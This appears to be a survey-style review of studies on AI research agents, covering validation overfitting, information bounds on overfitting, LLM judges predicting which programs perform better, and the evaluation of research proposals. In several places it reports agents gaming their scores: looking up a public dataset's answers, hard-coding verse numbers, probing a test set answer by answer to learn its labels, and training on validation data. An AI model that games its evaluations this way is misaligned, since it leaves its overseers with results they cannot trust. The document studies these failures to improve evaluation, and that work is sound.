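The AIRA2 experiment shows that agents overfit little when they cannot see the validation answers. Agents in the earlier systems could see the answers, so they may have overfitted through a kind of memorisation that AIRA2 prevents.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also made four changes at once: they fixed the split, hid the answers, scored solutions externally and used separate data for the final choice. The small difference between choosing on the search part and on the final part suggests that the separate data mattered least. We can't tell from the results how much each of the other three changes mattered, so lucky splits, scoring bugs and agents that gamed their own scores could each have caused much of the loss.

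The decline was also small in the comparison version. Its percentile rank fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Performance looks roughly flat at the times in the table, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues say it peaked early and then fell. They also warn that real overfitting may appear once agents have more computing power.

Hiding the answers helps only if the agent cannot find them elsewhere. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but an audit found problems with five of those results. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, looked up the answers and scored 100%. Winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are also public, so the model may have recalled some of them from its training data.

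The random split does not test how models handle distribution shift. *Dense Feature Representation over Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes an entry to a recommendation contest whose test data came from a different period. A change meant to reduce memorisation slightly lowered the validation score but raised the test score. Giving the model more room to memorise individual users and items had the opposite effect in four separate runs. The effects were small, but an agent choosing by validation score would have made the wrong decision each time, even if it had carefully hidden the answers.

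Validation scores are still unreliable with newer models. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where agents improve a system over many rounds, GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scored 13.5% on the test set, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3. This compares the best results of different agents, so it doesn't measure how well one agent chooses among its own candidates.

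### A limit on how much an agent can overfit

A mathematical bound explains why an agent can reuse validation data many times without overfitting much. The gap depends on how much information from the validation data has found its way into the final model. If L bits are enough to specify the model to someone who has the training data but not the validation data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

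gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of validation items and the gap is a difference in accuracy, between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with one model fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the chance that its validation score is too high by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). L bits can specify at most 2^L different models, so the chance that any of their scores is too high by more than t is at most 2^L × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

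In the first example, the agent chose among 100 models. Seven bits are enough to say which one, since 2⁷ is 128. With 1,000 validation items and δ = 0.05, the bound is

√((7 × 0.693 + 3.0) ÷ 2,000) = 0.063, or 6.3 points

The expected inflation was 3.2 points. The bound is higher because it has to hold 95% of the time and for models of any accuracy. The coin-tossing ensemble needs 100 bits, one per program to record whether the agent reversed it. That raises the bound to 19 points, above the actual gap of 10.

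The formula doesn't include the number of models the agent tried. An agent could run 500 experiments and end up with a model that a colleague could build from one line of instructions. The bound for the model built from that line would be low, because general knowledge of machine learning doesn't count towards L.

### Testing the bound on research agents

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether the strategies that agents find are this short. A Claude agent, the explorer, improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, using validation scores as feedback. A second agent read the explorer's record and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from only this summary, the training data and some starter code.

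The researchers did this on eight datasets, for tasks such as recognising images and predicting text, each time the explorer set a new best score. In 38 of 41 cases, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. Without a summary, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, yet a 16-token summary was enough. With 8 tokens, performance dropped sharply, because the summary no longer had room for details such as how much text to process at a time.

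These results support the explanation but give only a weak guarantee. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary is about 20 points with 5,000 validation items and 6 points with 50,000. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues agree that it is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely even though real summaries use a small technical vocabulary.

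Limiting what the explorer could learn gave a tighter guarantee. After each attempt, the explorer received one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far, instead of a score. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of feedback can lead to the seventh improvement, or about 24 bits. On the five classification datasets, a refined version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps were between 0 and 1.9. On all eight datasets, the one-bit explorers did at least as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores, so the agents evidently needed to know little more than whether a change had helped.

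If the explanation is right, a model that has overfitted should be impossible to reproduce from a short summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Some explorers trained their models on it. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the validation result at every one of those 38 checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64.

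Reproduction could therefore be a way to judge a candidate without hidden cases, though it requires training the model again. It was tested on blatant overfitting and may miss milder cases. It also fails if the language model memorised the validation data during its own training, because a short summary could then prompt it to recall far more information than the summary contains.

### Two coding agents before and after a held-out split

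*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast between visible and hidden answers in a working product. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, wrote software for an app that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. Given an error-prone transcript of a recording, the program must identify the verses and mark where each begins, or reject the recording if it is not recitation. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The score measures error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

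In the first round, the agents could measure their score on all 258 recordings, and a report showed them the correct verses for each mistake. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, where lower is better. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched a garbled transcript directly to its answer. Because the agents could test on every recording, no unseen data remained to show how much of Codex's lead would hold on new recordings.

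For the second round, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 recordings for a final test, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the reports and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared. The researchers made all four changes together, so we can't tell from the study which one was responsible. Telling the agents about the test may have mattered less than it seems, because agents that no longer see the answers have little to memorise.

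Codex still had the larger gap between visible and held-out scores, but its programs found and split verses in unseen recordings more accurately, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121 for Claude. Claude did better on the full score (0.121 compared with 0.251, where lower is better), but only because one Codex program accepted a recording that was not recitation. The test contained just two such recordings, and each mistake on them added 0.5 to a program's score. With three runs per agent, neither result is strong evidence about which agent is better in general.

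The visible scores were poor predictors of the size of the held-out errors, but a reasonable guide for choosing between programs. The program with the best visible score, 0.0075, had an error of 0.087 on the held-out recordings, more than ten times as high. Across the six programs, the rank correlation between visible scores and held-out errors in finding and splitting verses was 0.83. It was 0.66 when the held-out score also counted the wrongly accepted recording.

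## Predicting which solution is better without running it

Running a machine-learning program on MLE-bench can take up to nine hours, but a language model can read the program in seconds. If its judgement were good enough, an agent could write many programs and run only the promising ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 18,438 pairs of programs, using the hidden test scores to decide which program in each pair was better.

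### What the judge reads

The programs came from two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, working on 26 MLE-bench tasks ranging from grading essays to predicting volcanic eruptions. The agents produced 1,329 programs that ran successfully. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates and limited how often the same method appeared, which left 895. They then paired programs for the same task and dropped pairs without a clear winner. Many of the programs were poor early attempts, but all ran, so the judge could not succeed just by spotting broken code.

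For each pair, the judge gets the task description, both programs and a written report on the data. To make the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that measures the data, for instance by counting the examples in each class. A person checks that the script ran without errors, and GPT-5.1 then turns the script's output into prose. When the output showed that only 8.5% of examples were positive, GPT-5.1 wrote that accuracy would be a misleading measure. GPT-5.1 is instructed to explain what each finding implies for different kinds of model without recommending any.

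In one task, the programs had to predict how people would rate questions and answers. One program used an elaborate neural network, and the other used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. According to the report, there were only about 5,500 training examples. The judge reasoned that the network would overfit so little data and correctly chose LightGBM, while people who compared the two programs preferred the network.

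### How often the judge is right

| Method | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0% |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |
| Choosing the better validation score | 72.2% |

For the complexity rule, a language model rated the complexity of each program's code, model and data processing from 1 to 10. The rule did little better than chance, so the judges must have relied on more than a preference for complex programs.

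Accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 76% of pairs in a task about matching patent phrases, but on only 39% in a task about predicting forest cover. It did worse than a coin toss on seven of the 26 tasks. Some of those tasks had few pairs, but an agent facing a new task would not know in advance whether to trust the judge. The 18,438 pairs also provide less evidence than 18,438 independent comparisons would, because they overlap heavily (50 programs make 1,225 pairs) and twelve tasks supply 78% of them.

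Zheng and colleagues also measured what the data report and step-by-step reasoning each contributed. They tested the report on the full set of pairs and the reasoning on a subset of 2,292:

| What DeepSeek-V3.2 had | Reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task description and programs | Yes | 56.7% |
| The same, plus context that didn't match the programs | Yes | 56.8% |
| The same, plus the data script's output | Yes | 59.0% |
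| The same, plus the written report | Yes | 61.3% |
| The same, plus the written report | No | 55.9% |

The result with mismatched context rules out the possibility that any extra text would help, so the gain must come from facts about the right data or from GPT-5.1's comments on them. Those comments can be close to advice. For example, the report for the patent task included a comment that methods exploiting the identity of one of the two phrases would probably score well. The bare script output provided half of the gain, so GPT-5.1's interpretation may have provided the rest.

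Reasoning mattered about as much as the report. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 4.6 for leaving out the report.

### Choosing among five candidates

DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61% of the time. When it had to rank five, it put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Any judge this noisy would show most of that drop, because each extra candidate is another chance for a mediocre program to be overrated. Zheng and colleagues instead conclude that the model can't keep its judgements consistent beyond pairs.

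Suppose the judge's impression of each program is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. If r is the correlation between impression and quality, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

An accuracy of 61.3% corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.35. A judge with that correlation would pick the best of five solutions about 33% of the time, so the observed 31% is only slightly worse than expected.

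Finding the best program is also a strict test, because the second best may be nearly as good. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, point out that under the same assumptions, a selection method achieves a share r of the oracle's gain, however many candidates there are. DeepSeek-V3.2 would therefore achieve about 35% of the gain. Validation scores, with a pairwise accuracy of 72.2%, would achieve about 64%, but only after every program had been run. These estimates are rough and probably somewhat too high, because Zheng and colleagues dropped the closest pairs.

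### Confidence and model size

The judge also gives each choice a confidence score from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose with confidence, so Zheng and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated. However, this pattern shows discrimination, not calibration, because it shows that the scores separate more reliable choices from less reliable ones. Discrimination is enough for an agent that only needs to know when to trust the judge, as long as someone sets a sensible threshold.

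To test the effect of size, they ran five Qwen models with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy barely changed beyond 30 billion parameters. They concluded that making models bigger is not enough and that reasoning matters more.

The comparison supports this only for models that answer without extended reasoning, since all four models with published sizes are of that kind. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did poorly in that mode. The series also mixes general models with ones specialised for code, which could hide an effect of size. The best evidence for the value of reasoning is the comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without it, since nothing else changed.

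### An agent that runs one proposal in ten

Zheng and colleagues built the judge into ForeAgent, an agent based on AIDE. AIDE runs every change it proposes, whereas ForeAgent proposes ten at a time, compares the resulting programs in pairs and runs only the winner. It uses a confidence threshold of 0.7 to guard against uncertain choices.

They gave both agents 12 hours on each of five scientific tasks and repeated every run three times. The scores are the percentage of human competitors that the agent beat:

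| Task | AIDE | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how fast RNA degrades | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | 47.5 | 53.1 |
| Predicting pressure in a ventilator | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Finding cacti in aerial photographs | 69.8 | 87.7 |
| Finding cancer in tissue images | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Average | 69.5 | 73.9 |

ForeAgent explored 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE and reached its peak about six times as fast. Its average score was 4.4 points (6%) higher than AIDE's. But the cactus task accounts for four fifths of that difference, and AIDE's scores on two of the other tasks left almost no room for improvement.

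A version that ran the top two programs instead of one averaged 64.2, worse than AIDE. Zheng and colleagues suggest that running more programs exposed the agent to more misleading validation scores. Chance is another plausible explanation, because results varied widely between runs. If chance can move the average by nearly 10 points, it could also account for a gain of 4.4.

The effect on individual steps is more convincing. When AIDE tried to improve a program, the test score rose 30% of the time, compared with 53% for ForeAgent.

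*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with 20 tasks and ten runs of each. At every step, the agent wrote 15 programs, and an untrained judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The judge also saw earlier programs with their validation scores. The agent and the judge were both Qwen3.6-27B, so any gain could not have come from using a stronger model as the judge.

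On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 with random picks to 0.711 with the judge's picks. An oracle that chose by test score at each step reached 0.759, so the judge achieved 36% of the possible improvement (0.027 of 0.075). With the judge, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score that random picks reached in 24, which is 1.6 times as fast. That is well below ForeAgent's sixfold speed-up but rests on better evidence, although the improvement was only just statistically significant.

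A third test found no clear gain in scores. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted ForeAgent's pairwise comparisons for 17 tasks and also showed the judge a prediction of what each program would print. The average percentile rose from 45.4 to 47.1, a gain smaller than the margin of error. A small model trained on past runs made the predictions, which matched the real output for 77.9% of programs, compared with 41.1% for the best untrained model.

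### What newer models can predict

Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2025. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested five newer models on 269 proposed changes to programs for eight MLE-bench tasks. Each model received the current program and its score, a description of the change, and the new code, then predicted the new score. Accuracy at predicting whether the score would rise or fall ranged from 69% (Kimi K3) to 82% (Claude Opus 5.5).

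The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.36 for Kimi K3 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. By the formula above, these correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 62% and 75%. The best current model therefore looks much better than DeepSeek-V3.2, but this test was probably easier. The judge knew the starting program's score, and half of the changes had been written to make the program worse, which spread the outcomes further apart.

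More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the other two. Only Claude Opus 5.5 benefited from a description of the data, and most of these differences were within the margin of error. The models did not favour their own ideas. Accuracy again depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions closely matched the outcomes on one tabular data task but were almost unrelated to them on a leaf classification task.

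Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated the size of large changes. When a change was worth two units, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete knowledge would show this pattern, because the largest changes are partly surprises. Someone using the forecasts needs to know the reverse, which is how large a change turns out to be when the model predicts a given size. This follows from the squared correlation and the slope of the line that relates predictions to outcomes:

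average actual change per unit predicted = r² ÷ slope

The ratio of actual to predicted change was 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5 (0.49 ÷ 0.61) and 0.62 for Kimi K3 (0.13 ÷ 0.21). Across all five models, the actual changes were 20% to 38% smaller than predicted, although the ranking was useful.

Showing a model past results can improve its predictions more than switching to a stronger model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models that had not been trained for the task to predict the effects of 160 changes to the training of a small language model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. When the prompt also contained the results of 320 earlier experiments on the same system, the range was 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with the earlier results beat the strongest without them. With one model,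 raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the earlier results at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

Records from other systems helped less and could mislead. For example, one proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that averaged the most similar records predicted an improvement of 0.018. But this system already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. A language model that had no records but could read the existing set-up predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

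### Whether prediction can add to running the code

Zheng and colleagues treat the 72.2% accuracy of validation scores as an indirect ceiling on prediction accuracy. They argue that predicting from a program's text can't in theory do better than running it, so any gain beyond the ceiling would come from fitting noise. To support this, they cite Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem rules out a perfect judge of all programs, but it doesn't limit how often a judge can be right about ordinary ones.

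The argument also conflates running the programs on the hidden cases with running them on validation data. Running both on the hidden cases would settle which is better, but an agent has only its own validation data. The validation score only predicts how a program will do on the hidden cases, and it can be distorted by luck or by mistakes in how the program scores itself. A judge that reads the code can notice problems that the score doesn't reflect. For instance, it might find a bug in the scoring function and know to ignore a perfect score.

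The same bell-curve assumptions give an idea of how much a judge could add. Suppose validation scores are right on 72.2% of pairs, the judge on 61.5%, and their errors are independent. Each source's weight depends on its correlation with true quality:

weight = r² ÷ (1 − r²)

This gives weights of 0.70 for the validation score and 0.14 for the judge, which sum to 0.84. That corresponds to a combined correlation of 0.68 and a pairwise accuracy of 73.7%, so adding this judge would raise accuracy by only 1.5 points from 72.2%. The judge would matter mainly when two validation scores were close. A judge that was right on 75% of pairs would raise accuracy to about 79%, provided its errors were independent of the validation score's.

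In the one direct test, Foster and colleagues showed Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5 the code and validation scores of up to ten programs that had already been run, and had them choose the final one. Neither model did significantly better than taking the program with the highest validation score. However, the agent in this test used AIRA2's external scoring, which makes validation scores unusually reliable. A judge has more to add when programs score themselves, as they did in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but nobody has run the same kind of test in that setting.

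Prediction can be more useful when the run is incomplete. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the results up to that point and a description of the change, and each correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. The early results could not include the effect of the later change, so the two language models must have used what they knew about training. However, the 36 pairs come from a single set of runs, and no method in the study reliably predicted which runs would fail.

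Small experiments can also improve a judge's predictions. Foster and colleagues asked GPT-5 which program in each of 1,000 pairs, taken from image, video and audio tasks, would lead to the better result after further work. GPT-5 was right 64.7% of the time when it only read the programs. It was right 78.5% of the time when it had about five minutes to run cut-down versions of them, and 84.0% when it had four hours. Testing on all the data predicted the outcome better than testing on a sample. Adding the five-minute experiments to the full agent raised its average score from 0.711 to 0.729, even though their running time counted towards the 24-hour limit.

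## Judging research methods and proposals

A research method, such as a new way to train models, is much more useful if it also works on data and models that its inventor never tried. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, Claude agents invented training methods, and researchers then tried the best ones in other settings.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents working on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels, mistakes included. It stands in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was

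performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the new method − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.97.

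The 0.97 is effectively a validation score. The agents were never shown the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

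Trying the methods on new tasks was therefore a better test. The researchers used two of the agents' best methods to train models to recognise correct mathematical answers and correct code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

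The second method failed on code because it relied on the predictions the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Someone who had compared the model's accuracy on the two could have foreseen the problem.

The researchers also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it raised the score by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues also tried only one simple way of extracting the production model's own preferences, so the failure is weak evidence about the agents' other methods.

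Even a test on different data can miss a shortcut. When agents worked directly on the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the code task, agents grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and learned which groups were more often right. These shortcuts also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to detect overfitting, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks would also pass a test on new photographs that contained such marks.

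None of this shows whether the agents knew which methods would transfer, because Wen and colleagues did not ask them to predict it and ran the transfer tests themselves. The closest evidence comes from early trials in which Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments. Many of these ideas sounded principled but failed, and agents that committed to them made much less progress than agents that started from a vague direction. Agents that were free to plan their own work did better because they tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before starting a full run.

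### Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

The methods in the August study transferred more consistently. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each kind, using small models that took about 30 minutes to train.

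The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, so agents could not succeed by fitting a single benchmark.

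The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the method with the best score on the known benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to put through two more tests. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the misbehaviour in almost all audits in which another model invented situations to provoke it.

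When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the variety of the provided benchmarks seems to have mattered. This fits Cole and colleagues' finding that what the checks cover matters more than how often agents check.

But beating an untrained model is an easy standard, because a method could lose most of its benefit on new data and still meet it. All ten methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers' check for lost ability could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so these methods passed.

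In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. Unlike in April's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the result looks worse, the solutions did not have to transfer from a smaller model, because the agent searched for them on the model it was meant to improve.

The August study came closer than the April one to recording predictions. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper about its method, which it could not change after seeing the results. One agent expected its training to carry over to "unseen pressured questions", meaning questions where the user pushes for a wrong answer. The agents wrote such papers for 1,601 methods, but the researchers did not ask for numerical forecasts. The agents also ranked several ideas before each experiment but trained only their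 first choice, so the results don't show whether the ranking was right.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven kinds of misbehaviour the researchers had worked on. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting an agent from a human idea made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. The starting idea may matter little when agents can make so many attempts.

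### Choosing experiments efficiently

Researchers often call the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this ability, how quickly a model reaches a good result when someone else has chosen the problem. Its eight machine-learning tasks are secret, but in a published example of the same type, the model must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

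The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the validation score. The test score stays hidden. Because every model works with the same coder, differences between models should come mainly from which experiments they choose and how they interpret the results. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

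Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each run with this baseline at the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach that score ÷ model's computing time to reach it

The multiplier is 2 if an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20. It is 0.5 if the model needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 20.

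Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out of all the comparisons hardly changed the result. The multiplier is partly indirect, because the newest models were compared with Claude Opus 5.0 and the result was converted into expert units.

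The right answer here is a measured outcome, so this is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. But the hidden test data came from the same source as the validation data, which made validation scores reliable, and a model could do well by following them. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring rule on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also harsh on the models, because the experts had kept their validation scores.

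Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took test cases from its training data, and these often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled the hidden cases it expected, which requires judging how the solution will have to generalise.

The experts were still better at recognising when an improvement might be due to luck. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

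Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting separately. They gave models the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in a run and asked them to predict the validation score of the next one, for 1,173 experiments in all. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and the lowest achievable error was about 0.21 because of random variation in training and scoring. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two values.

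Forecasting has improved steadily since 2024, but the compute multiplier has improved much faster, doubling about every three months since December 2025. Models have therefore become much more efficient at experimenting, while their ability to predict the results has improved more slowly. The models in this test were predicting validation scores, so even a perfect forecast would not reveal the gap between provided and hidden scores.

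### Comparing proposals with expert opinion

A researcher often has to choose a project before running any experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for 45 questions, including what research would help when defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail to generalise to new attacks.

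Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. Claude Fable 5 agreed with that researcher on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing the same preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and found 77% agreement.

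The result for Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, the score of a model that guessed would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the study tested 19 models. If all of them had guessed independently, the best one would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability, but this comparison used the same small set of pairs.

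Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals were written for different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it must have agreed with them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Those pairs are closer to the choice an agent faces among several solutions to one task. The models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised average accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

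The researchers' opinions are an uncertain guide. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, little more than chance. In the recorded discussions, 23% of their disagreements came from different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique would generalise. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could disagree with the experts and still be right about which project would succeed.

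### Spotting an unsound experiment

Even if a judge cannot predict a project's success, it might still recognise an experiment that cannot support its conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each proposal included the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but not its results. The researchers labelled proposals sound or unsound based on the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers had given the papers, and excluded papers with middling scores.

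Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received two versions of the instructions. The standard version asked for an assessment, while the strict version told the model to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Average of 12 models | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
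| Average accuracy on the two groups | 58.9% | 58.2% |

On average, the strict wording made the models harsher but no better at telling the two groups apart (last row). A judge that approved proposals at random would score 50% on this measure, whatever its approval rate. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% under the standard instructions to 69% under the strict ones. GPT-5.4 scored 70% under the standard instructions but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict ones.

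The reviewers had seen the complete papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the models did not have. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

Models can recognise an obvious mismatch between a hypothesis and the experiments meant to test it. When the researchers replaced parts of 100 sound proposals to create such mismatches between them, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The errors it missed in real proposals must have been subtler.

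Soundness is related to generalisation, because a flawed experiment can make a method look better than it is. If test data leaks into training, for example, a good score is weak evidence that the method will work on new cases. But a sound experiment can also show that a method works only on one dataset, so it can be correct to approve an experiment even though the method does not generalise.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

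Researchers can evaluate proposals without having anyone rate them, by comparing them with later publications. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals in four areas, including code generation and automated research. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that people published in those areas in 2026.

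A language model compared each paper with the most similar proposals and checked whether they shared a problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way to see how much human researchers' ideas overlap. The proposals' overlap with the papers was only 18% of this human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. These results improved little when there were as many proposals as papers.

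A mismatch doesn't mean that a proposal would fail. One 2026 paper addressed the slow loading of "experts", the parts of a large model that are active only for some inputs, by training the model to reuse experts it had already loaded. One agent instead proposed predicting which experts the model would need and loading them early. The benchmark counts this as a different approach, but either could work. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the test, matched the most human ideas, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

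The expert reviews are more informative. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. The shortfall was largest, at 26 points, for proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

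But expected success is itself a forecast, and the comparison favours the papers because their authors had usually tried their ideas before publishing. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have affected how they judged them. Most of the tested models were small, and none was a leading model of late 2026.

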